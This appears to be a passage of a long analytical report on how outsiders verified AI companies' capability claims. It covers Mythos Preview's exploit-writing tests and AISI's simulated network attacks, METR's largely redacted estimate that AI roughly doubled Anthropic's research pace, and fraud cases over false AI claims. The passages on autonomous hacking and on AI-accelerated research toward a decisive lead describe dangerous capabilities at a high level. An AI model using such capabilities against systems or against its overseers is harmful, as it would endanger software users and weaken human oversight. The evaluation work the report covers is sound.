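Finding serious flaws didn't require Mythos. Schneier went further in an interview, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"*, saying that many smaller models were just as capable. Fort's tests do not support that, because none of the small models built a working attack. When he asked them how to get around one obstacle in attacking FreeBSD, several proposed plausible ideas, which he didn't test. None of the models arrived at the method Mythos had used. Fort wrote that Mythos-class ability "genuinely separates"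 at this kind of step.

### The Firefox figure

Anthropic's most striking result came from a test on Firefox. The company gave Mythos 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in one version of the browser, and asked it to turn them into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose. Mythos succeeded in 181 of 250 attempts, or 72.4%. Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts.

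Anthropic disclosed two large qualifications in the system card, the technical document that accompanied the model. Marcus was right that the test left out the browser's sandbox, which keeps an attacker who has taken over one part of the browser from reaching the rest of the computer. Almost every success also relied on the same two bugs, which Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had already fixed. With those two removed, the success rate fell to 4.4%, a figure critics took from a chart in the system card.

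*Against Credulous AI Hype* used the lower figure to criticise the podcaster Rob Wiblin for saying that Mythos could turn a Firefox bug into a serious attack 72% of the time. The criticism was fair because Mythos had mostly succeeded with the same two bugs, so the test is weak evidence of how it would do with a newly discovered one.

Another sceptic, flyingpenguin, went too far in *The Boy That Cried Mythos*. It argued that Opus 4.6 had found the bugs and that even the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 could recognise the best two, so Mythos was better only at the "mechanical" work of writing the attack. But the test measured how well models write the attack, and the attack is what makes a flaw dangerous. Opus 4.6 had been given the same bugs and almost always failed.

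The 4.4% is also hard to interpret because some flaws don't allow this kind of attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites an estimate that only 60–70% of the flaws in a similar test allow it, even with standard protections off. According to the system card, Mythos exploited four different Firefox bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

Carlini and colleagues said that Mythos had also written a browser attack that combined four flaws and did escape the sandbox. They could not describe it without putting users at risk, so they published a hash.

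### How a hash commitment works

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single letter produces a completely different one. If the function is secure, nobody can feasibly recover the file from the string or find a second file with the same string. Someone can therefore publish the string now and the file months later, which cryptographers call a commitment. Anyone can run the function on the file and confirm that the publisher had that exact file on the earlier date.

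Carlini and colleagues' post lists 15 hashes of reports and working attacks, made with SHA-3, a public standard. Two are for browser attacks, six are for ways an ordinary user could gain greater control over a computer, and one is for a way past a phone's lock screen. They promised to replace each hash with a link to the document once disclosure was over, at most 135 days after Anthropic reported the flaw. On 17 July the post still showed only hashes, which the deadline allowed for any flaw reported since early March.

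A hash proves very little when it is first published. The file behind it could even be empty, as noted in a footnote to the post. Even when Anthropic publishes the document, readers will have to take its word that the model found the flaw without help. But Anthropic said what kind of flaw or attack each document described and promised to publish them all, so people would notice if one were missing or disappointing. The hashes made this part of the announcement more credible than an unsupported claim, although 15 documents are a small fraction of several thousand flaws. Fort used the same method for a 26-year-old error that his scanner had found in FreeBSD and that FreeBSD's security team was still investigating.

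In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found using Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so Anthropic could describe both in detail.

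### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

At least one independent body, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), had access to the model, though Khlaaf had objected that Anthropic was not allowing even a limited release for independent evaluation. AISI carried out a third-party evaluation, in which a body other than the developer tests a model using access the developer grants, and published the results within a week of the announcement.

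AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports on two kinds of test. In the first, a model had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at the expert level, where no model had completed any task before April 2025. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

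The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos would be able to attack a well-defended system. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported this as a finding that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks", although AISI hadn't tested it on one. The article quoted AISI's more careful wording further down.

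On 13 May AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* This version completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, an improvement at least that large would appear about one time in five even if the two versions were equally good. But the newer version also completed a second simulated attack, on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. Neither the earlier version nor any other model had ever finished it.

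OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the earlier Mythos. Results like this led some sceptics to conclude that Mythos was nothing special. According to Epoch AI, the sceptics weren't necessarily wrong, but many of the comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic's partners had.

### Seven months ahead of the trend

Marcus had also called Mythos only incrementally better than its predecessors. Computer scientist Cal Newport made a similar case in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, based on a single benchmark, CyberGym, on which Mythos scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. He called this solid incremental progress, but the same scores also mean that Mythos failed about half as often. In CyberGym, the model gets a description of a known flaw and has to trigger a crash, so the benchmark doesn't test whether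 it can find new flaws or build a full attack. Epoch AI suspected that Mythos was already close to the highest possible score, in which case the benchmark could not have shown a larger gain.

On 11 June Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published a review of the public evidence. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws, into one index and compared Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some scores came from the companies themselves, but the index also included AISI's tests and public benchmarks that were still hard enough to separate the two models.

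Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploiting flaws and much better at it than GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, but GPT-5.5 was ahead of it too, so Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was shorter than seven months.

### Was Mythos better at finding flaws?

Recorded flaws rose sharply after the announcement. Epoch AI looked at 21 major organisations and found that they recorded 142% more high-severity and critical flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. Mozilla said that early access to Mythos had helped it identify 271 security flaws in Firefox 150, while Opus 4.6 had found 22 in Firefox 148. In May, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) said that AI-written bug reports had been known mostly as unwanted slop only a few months earlier.

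The counts would rise if Mythos were much better at finding flaws, but also if organisations searched harder. Anthropic was covering up to $100 million of their searching, and OpenAI had a similar programme, Daybreak. Mozilla credited other AI models as well as Mythos. The total was also growing before Mythos appeared. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post by a security tester on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that 2025 had the highest number of reported flaws of any year until then.

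A fair test would give two models the same code and the same budget, and the security company XBOW came close to this. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that XBOW had ten experts test Mythos Preview and found that it missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6. Mythos did have an advantage in finding flaws, but XBOW also estimated that letting GPT-5.5 work for longer would often produce equal or better results for less money.

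One of the hardest tests was curl, a data transfer program with perhaps thirty billion installations, according to daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, had been promised access to Mythos but never got it. Instead, someone with access scanned curl for him and sent a report on 6 May. The report listed five "confirmed" security flaws. Stenberg's team judged one to be a real flaw of low severity and another an ordinary bug. They judged the other three to be false positives because curl's documentation already described the behaviour.

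Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos had been "primarily marketing". He saw no sign that it found more, or more advanced, problems than earlier AI tools. Those tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so Mythos had fewer easy flaws left to find. He still called AI tools significantly better at finding flaws than any traditional code analyser, and he praised the same report for describing about twenty other bugs with barely any false positives.

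Epoch AI took the curl result as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found everything Mythos could have found there. That may be true, but curl still had more flaws to find. By late May Stenberg's team had twelve confirmed flaws waiting for its next release, a record for the project, and researchers using AI were sending it more than one report a day. The single Mythos scan had probably missed several of the twelve. Mythos could have done better with more runs, so the result is some evidence against a great leap in finding flaws but weak evidence of the most Mythos could do.

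Epoch AI concluded that it was unclear how much better Mythos was at finding flaws. It thought the model's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. These would matter a great deal to people like Stenberg, who was spending almost all his working days on security reports.

### How long the answers took

| Question | Answer | Time after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
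| Had small models matched Mythos? | Only in spotting flaws in preselected code, and most raised false alarms | 2 days |
| Could Mythos exploit 72% of Firefox flaws? | No, nearly all successes used two bugs | The answer was in the system card from the start, and critics were citing it within a week |
| Could it carry out attacks that earlier models couldn't? | Yes, on a weakly defended network | 1 week |
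| Was it well ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws? | Yes, by about seven months | 9 weeks |
| Was it much better at finding flaws? | Unclear, because spending rose too | Still open after 9 weeks |

It is harder to say whether Mythos was too dangerous to release. In June, Marcus pointed out in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that the world had not ended and that Anthropic was now selling Mythos, with some guardrails added, to anyone who could pay. But Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release models of this kind once it had better safeguards. The lack of a disaster is also weak evidence, because few people had access to Mythos during those two months and many of them were using it to fix software. Epoch AI thought wide access to such abilities would probably force software makers to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

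No one fully answered Khlaaf's and Schneier's questions about false alarms. Partners' reports were encouraging, but by the time of Epoch AI's review the public evidence didn't include a false-positive rate for everything Mythos had flagged. The sceptics were right to ask for one, but those who dismissed the whole announcement as marketing were wrong about Mythos's ability to build attacks, as AISI's first results showed within a week.

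## Faster AI research inside Anthropic and what outsiders were shown

AISI could test Mythos Preview's hacking ability by giving the model a network to attack. Anthropic was also using its models to help build their successors, and outsiders had no comparable way to find out how well that was working. On 5 November 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. METR reached that estimate after working inside the company for eleven weeks, and Anthropic did not let it publish most of its best evidence.

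### Why faster research could produce a decisive lead

An AI that speeds up AI research helps build a better AI, which can speed up research further. Suppose two companies start level and one improves its models twice as fast. After a year, it is a year ahead at its rival's pace. If its better models then let it work three times as fast as its rival, its lead grows by two more years over the following year. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict many years of progress within months once AI agents automate the research. This ability is the most likely to produce a decisive lead because no other AI ability feeds back into AI progress so directly.

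A company gets such a lead only if its rivals don't speed up too, and METR studied only Anthropic. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the document Anthropic filed before selling shares as a plan to "close the loop", meaning to have AI improve AI, and as a claim that Anthropic will otherwise lose to its rivals.

Faster research inside a company gives outsiders no product to try. They see only the next model, often late. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, staff began using an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the public heard of the model. Even when released models improve faster, the cause could be more computing power, more staff or one good human idea. In April Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of the four public measures it examined, mainly in programming and mathematics, but public scores could not show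 how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

### What METR could see

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing power used to build models), headcount and AI use. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

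*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither tested the unreleased models itself nor asked to try them. One of the most useful records was the date on which each model became available to most employees, which let METR put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the ones it sold.

Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Partway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on that question.

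### How METR measured progress

METR's main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index created by Epoch AI. The index combines many benchmarks into one score, using a statistical method that jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability. Models that took different tests can then be compared on the same scale.

METR fitted one trend line to Anthropic's scores from March 2024 to October 2025 and another to the scores since. The second line is 1.9 times as steep, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

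The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions, such as a different spread of task difficulty, METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic may have had a slow period before October 2025, which would make its later progress look faster by comparison. The newest models also score so well on many of the benchmarks that those benchmarks barely distinguish between them.

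Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. They based this partly on evidence they could not publish, and said 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not have surprised them. The conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. AP (2026) left out this restriction when it summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago".

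### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the extra speed by October 2026, with a rough guess of 80%. On the simplest reading, Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate, and would have been improving them at about 1.2 times that old rate without AI's help.

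Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the research speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers had seen early signs of it doing so.

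If AI is doubling the company's overall progress, it must be speeding up individual researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models get better because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each contributed half of past progress, or half a unit a year. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, it still supplies half a unit a year, so methods have to supply one and a half units to bring the total to two, which means they have to improve three times as fast.

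Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the two matter equally, so tripling the rate of discovery with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for a smaller effect on methods, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times. The easiest ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra's best guess for the present is about ten times.

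Anthropic's employees gave a similar figure in informal Slack polls, saying on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. But they voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, calls the factor of ten very uncertain too.

Before METR's report, outsiders had tried to estimate the effect from public figures. Anthropic had said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, put that figure into several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. That is doubtful, because the agents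 that built Cursor's browser wrote about 80 times as much code as a similar program needed. Kwa noted that others at METR disagreed.

### What the redactions hid

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a summary of the redactions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster.

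Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said the redacted details were commercially sensitive. That is plausible, because a method that doubled one company's progress would be valuable to its competitors. But any company could give the same reason, whether the redacted evidence was strong or weak.

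Readers of the public version can follow METR's reasoning about the index and see how the result changes with the assumptions. Anyone can also check the scores of released models on public benchmarks, but these give a weaker result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. METR's scores for recent internal models, which outsiders can't run, make a lasting acceleration more likely and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

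They also can't check the 80% estimate, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. METR could not publish estimates of how fast methods were improving or details of what might slow progress down. Those details matter most for a decisive lead, because the doubling could level off if computing power for experiments is about to run short, or compound if nothing slows progress. Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but the analysis behind that finding was redacted.

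METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Readers have good reason to give that judgement some weight, because METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, described each important redaction, and disclosed facts that might count against it. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also pointed out that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

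Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to put it together. Publishing everything would have let more people debate the answer but might not have settled it. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic for it.

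### Understating the speed-up

Anthropic claimed too little here, whereas in most of the earlier cases companies or their executives claimed too much. It wrote in its public August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate was just under two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but then added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

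METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Calling this "not yet a factor of 2" is accurate, but Anthropic's readers didn't have the figure and could as easily have imagined 1.3. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The difference mattered because Anthropic had an early-warning safety threshold at a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. The public learned this in November, about three months after the risk report.

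Anthropic may have rounded down out of caution, because it suspected its estimate was too high. Readers still got too low a figure, and they would have been misled further if they had discounted it as hype, as with OpenAI's test of GPT-4 and biological weapons. According to Mowshowitz, even Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

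In May, METR (2026) had also criticized Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. By November, METR thought this was happening.

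### What Anthropic said in April

Anthropic had considered the same question in April, in the system card for Mythos Preview. The model had improved on its predecessors by more than the earlier trend predicted. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the card, records that the new trend line was 1.86 to 4.28 times as steep as the old one, depending on where Anthropic placed the break between them. The range is wide because a late break leaves very few models to fit the second line to.

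Even the lowest of these ratios was close to two, but Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross its threshold, which it then described as compressing two years of progress into one. Its reason was that the gains came from human research rather than AI's help. It had interviewed the people responsible, but said it could not publish the details because they would give away the research. It also reported that in the first weeks of internal use, staff had credited Mythos Preview with major research contributions of its own, but that these claims did not hold up when the company investigated them.

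The April conclusion may well have been correct. METR also thinks that factors other than AI played a large part in the early acceleration, though Anthropic admitted holding its conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". But outsiders had to trust both Anthropic's claim in April that AI was not responsible and METR's claim in November that it mostly was, because Anthropic was protecting its research methods.

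Anthropic's later statements gave little sign of a change. In June Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 remained well below the level of its human engineers at AI research, and that its capabilities were "on the expected trendline of improvement". METR's tests supported this. But a model can be on the expected trendline even when the trendline has become steeper. The card for Mythos 5.1, in which Anthropic again assessed the risk as low, also compared the model with human researchers, though a model can be much worse than a researcher and still make that researcher much faster. In late September, Mowshowitz notes, the card for Claude Opus 5.5 did give a speed-up figure of at least 1.5 times.

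### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's safety rules, its Responsible Scaling Policy, include a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the version that took effect in July has two conditions for meeting it. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects its models to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that the acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating the research rather than to growth in computing power or other inputs.

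In the first week of November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's report, it said in an amended share filing that it had met the threshold. But it based this statement on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Cotra had argued on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, because METR's estimate was about two and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic's more cautious wording is defensible because METR's estimate could easily be as low as 1.3, and because the policy compares progress with the fastest earlier rate, while METR compared it with the average over 19 months. If Anthropic's fastest sustained period was faster than that average, the same progress would give a ratio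 below two.

The acceleration meets the policy's threshold whether Anthropic has observed it or expects it, but the distinction matters to outsiders. They could in principle compare a claim about current models with METR's figures, while a claim about future models depends on Anthropic's forecasts, which METR saw but could not publish.

### Harder to measure from outside

METR can also test public models without a company's help, and its results point the same way. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives new time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A model with an eight-hour horizon has an even chance of finishing a task that takes a skilled person a full working day, though the model may take only minutes.

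The best model's time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

These successes are making the tests less useful. Timing people on tasks that take several days is slow and expensive, so METR has to estimate the length of some tasks. A test that the best models nearly always pass can't show which is ahead. Tasks with checkable answers also leave out much of what researchers do, such as deciding which question to work on.

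METR therefore added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI hype, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

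Companies train models largely by rewarding answers that a computer can check, which may be why judgement has lagged behind. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. If research judgement keeps lagging, people will still choose the experiments and AI will mostly make them quicker to run, which would limit how far the acceleration can compound. The tests covered only public models, so they can't show whether the judgement of the models Anthropic uses internally has begun to catch up.

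## What separated the true claims from the inflated ones

METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic to judge one claim about faster research, while a columnist exposed Google's Gemini video by asking the company a question. The table compares all six cases. OpenAI has two rows because it made a false claim and a true one about similar problems, seven months apart. The number of days is the time between the company's claim and the first serious check the public could read.

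| Claim | What outsiders could inspect | Who checked it first | Days | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: Gemini chats about what it sees and hears | The video and a blog post with many of the prompts | A journalist | 1 | Too high |
| Cognition: Devin can do real Upwork jobs | The video, the client's listing and the code repository | A software developer | About 30 | Too high |
| Cursor: AI agents built a browser from scratch | The code | A software developer | 2 | Too high |
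| OpenAI, October 2025: GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems | The older papers with the solutions | The mathematician who keeps the list | Under 8 | Too high |
| OpenAI, May 2026: a model disproved the unit distance conjecture | The proof | Nine mathematicians | 0 | Right |
| Anthropic: Mythos Preview beats all but the best people at finding and exploiting flaws | A few fixed flaws, test results and 15 hashes | A competitor's chief scientist, then the UK's AISI | 2, then about 7 | Roughly right on exploiting, unclear on finding |
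| Anthropic: AI has sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2 | Scores of released models | METR | About 90 | Probably too low |

### Public evidence brought faster answers

Outsiders got answers fastest when a company had published its work or a detailed account of it. Cursor's code, OpenAI's proof and Google's blog post each let outsiders seriously check the company's claim within two days. Anthropic published very little about how it measured its research speed-up, and the public waited about three months for answers.

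Devin is an exception. Public evidence only helps if somebody checks it, and although everything needed to check the Upwork video was public, about a month passed before Carl Brown compared the video with the client's listing.

The first check can also mislead. Cursor's browser looked like a complete failure until Simon Willison ran a repaired version three days later.

Arranging for outside experts to test a claim was a better sign of accuracy than publishing evidence for it. OpenAI arranged such a test for its proof, and Anthropic did so for Mythos Preview. There is no sign that any company did this for the four inflated claims, though Cursor released all its code alongside one of them. A split this neat would occur by chance about one time in fifteen, and the pattern deserves less weight than that figure suggests because it was noticed only afterwards. It is still plausible, because a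 company that expects to fail a test has little reason to arrange one.

In all four inflated cases, the company's staff had also published something more accurate, such as Google's blog post of prompts or the caption in Cognition's launch post. The exaggeration was in the video, the slogan or the executive's post. Anyone can therefore make a good first check by reading the longest and driest document the company has published.

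### Experts did most of the checking

In six of the seven rows, the first serious check came from someone with technical knowledge of the subject. The exception is the Gemini video, which took less expertise to check because the main question was how Google had made it. Rivals contributed less. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind criticised OpenAI's October claim, but Thomas Bloom supplied the evidence against it. Stanislav Fort's tests of small models were useful, though AISI's tests did more to establish what Mythos Preview could do.

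The nine mathematicians, AISI and METR were not fully independent, because they all relied on a company for early or special access, whereas Brown and Bloom didn't need anyone's permission.

### Exaggerated claims that soon came true

Several of the inflated claims described something that was less than two years away. A live demonstration of conversation about video came about five months after the inflated claim, an apparently new AI solution to an Erdős problem came less than three months after, and a small browser built from scratch came about two weeks after.

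It is harder to say when the claim about Devin came true, because "AI software engineer" has no agreed test. Within two years AI was writing nearly all of Anthropic's code, by the company's own account, but people still directed the work.

Outsiders who caught a company exaggerating therefore learned very little about how far off the claimed capability was. But these companies were all leading AI developers or built on leading developers' models, and progress was very fast at the time. The same would not hold for a company with no working technology.

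### Tone, size and ridicule

The tone of a claim was a poor guide to its accuracy. Much of Anthropic's statement that AI could surpass nearly everyone at hacking held up, although it sounded at least as inflated as Google's defence of its video. Cursor's chief executive hedged his claim, but it was still inflated, and Anthropic's cautious statement about its research speed-up probably understated it.

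A company's size didn't predict whether its claims were true either. Google, one of the largest companies in the world, and Cognition, which had just raised $21 million, both exaggerated. OpenAI made both kinds of claim, a wrong one in October and a correct one in May.

Rivals scorned true claims as well as false ones. Hassabis was right about OpenAI's October post, but AISLE's marketing cited Fort's tests as evidence that specialised systems beat frontier models, although the tests did not support that claim for building attacks.

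### What exaggeration cost

The four companies that overclaimed suffered some embarrassment, but none is known to have paid a fine over these claims, and investors later valued Cognition at $26 billion.

Albert Saniger, by contrast, could go to prison. He founded Nate, a shopping app that supposedly used AI to complete purchases on any retail website after the user clicked "buy". In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud, each punishable by up to 20 years. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US investor-protection law, sued him at the same time. He denies the criminal charges, and no court has ruled on them.

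In February 2020 an investor asked Saniger how often a person had to step in. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), he replied that the automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and above 99% on the sites that mattered most to Nate's customers. The SEC alleges that people, including overseas contractors, were completing nearly every order by hand. In June 2021 an employee told him that the automation rate was "essentially zero". Nate raised more than $42 million in all, including about $34 million in a funding round that closed that month, and its investors lost nearly all of their investment. Saniger also sold $3 million of his own shares.

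One investor had tried the app before investing, and the purchase appeared to go through. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to make sure test purchases succeeded. He also allegedly gave staff a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that they could process those people's later orders promptly. Testing the app could not show whether a person or a machine had placed the order, because it went through either way.

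Nate had a dashboard that recorded the true rate. Prosecutors say Saniger restricted access to it and called the figures a trade secret (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting METR's report, but it had let METR see the evidence first. Investors who are refused access could similarly ask for an outsider to read the records and report only the conclusion.

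Nate is an exception to both the pattern about experts and the one about timing. Journalists exposed it in June 2022, when The Information questioned its use of AI, more than two years after Saniger's email to the investor. The technology was not imminent either. From autumn 2021 Nate automated some orders with simple bots, the kind Saniger had dismissed in his pitch to investors because they crashed whenever a shop changed its website. The company closed in January 2023 without ever having AI that could reliably complete purchases.

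MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reports that Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025 and is free on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* describes his case as the first over AI disclosures to head for trial instead of a settlement. The court set a September 2026 deadline for pretrial motions and scheduled a status conference for 5 November.

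Nate's alleged conduct was worse than Google's, because Gemini had at least produced the answers in its video. Saniger's claim was also easier to prosecute. He gave a specific figure to someone deciding whether to invest, and prosecutors can compare it with Nate's records. Proving that "the first AI software engineer" was false would be much harder. Quinn Emanuel sensibly advises companies to take particular care with concrete, verifiable figures, but this advice also gives companies a reason to stay vague, which makes their claims less informative.

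### Other cases over false AI claims

The SEC brought its first cases over false AI claims in March 2024, and two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000. Prosecutors then charged the former chief executive of Kubient, an advertising company, over its AI fraud detector. Kubient had told investors that the software caught about 300% more fraud than competing products, but, according to the SEC, it had analysed no actual data. The executive pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day. In January 2025 the SEC brought its first such case against a listed company, Presto Automation. According to StoneTurn, a consultancy, Presto's voice system for drive-through restaurants used another company's technology and needed a lot of human help.

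In two of the SEC's 2026 cases, AI seems to have been little more than a way to attract investors. In May the SEC (2026) charged a Texas man who had allegedly raised $12.3 million from about 150 people, partly by promising to use AI trading bots. In *Fake signals, frozen accounts*, Romero (2026) reports a suit over a fake AI trading platform that allegedly took $12.5 million from more than 300 investors.

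In August 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Air AI for allegedly deceiving customers by claiming that its tool could work autonomously and replace employees (DLA Piper, *FTC’s latest AI-washing case*, 2025). The March 2026 settlement included an $18 million judgment, but the FTC required the defendants to pay only $50,000 because they couldn't afford the full amount.

Cox Media Group and two partners agreed to pay $930,000 over a service called "Active Listening", which supposedly used AI to target ads based on conversations near people's smart devices. The FTC found that the companies were reselling email lists at a markup. It added that the service would have broken the law if it had worked as advertised. The settlement became final in August 2026, according to The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026).

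DiResta (2026) explains in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that the FTC now takes less action against AI tools themselves but still pursues false statements about what they can do. In December 2025, the agency set aside an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, because the possibility of misuse did not make the tool illegal.

None of these cases involved a leading AI developer, and many of the defendants had little or no working AI. Leading developers may face similar cases as they sell shares to the public. *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the SEC's enforcement chief, David Woodcock, told Reuters in October 2026 that the agency was examining what AI companies tell investors, but the report named no companies. Investors are also filing more AI-related securities class actions.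 Quinn Emanuel cites seven in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025.

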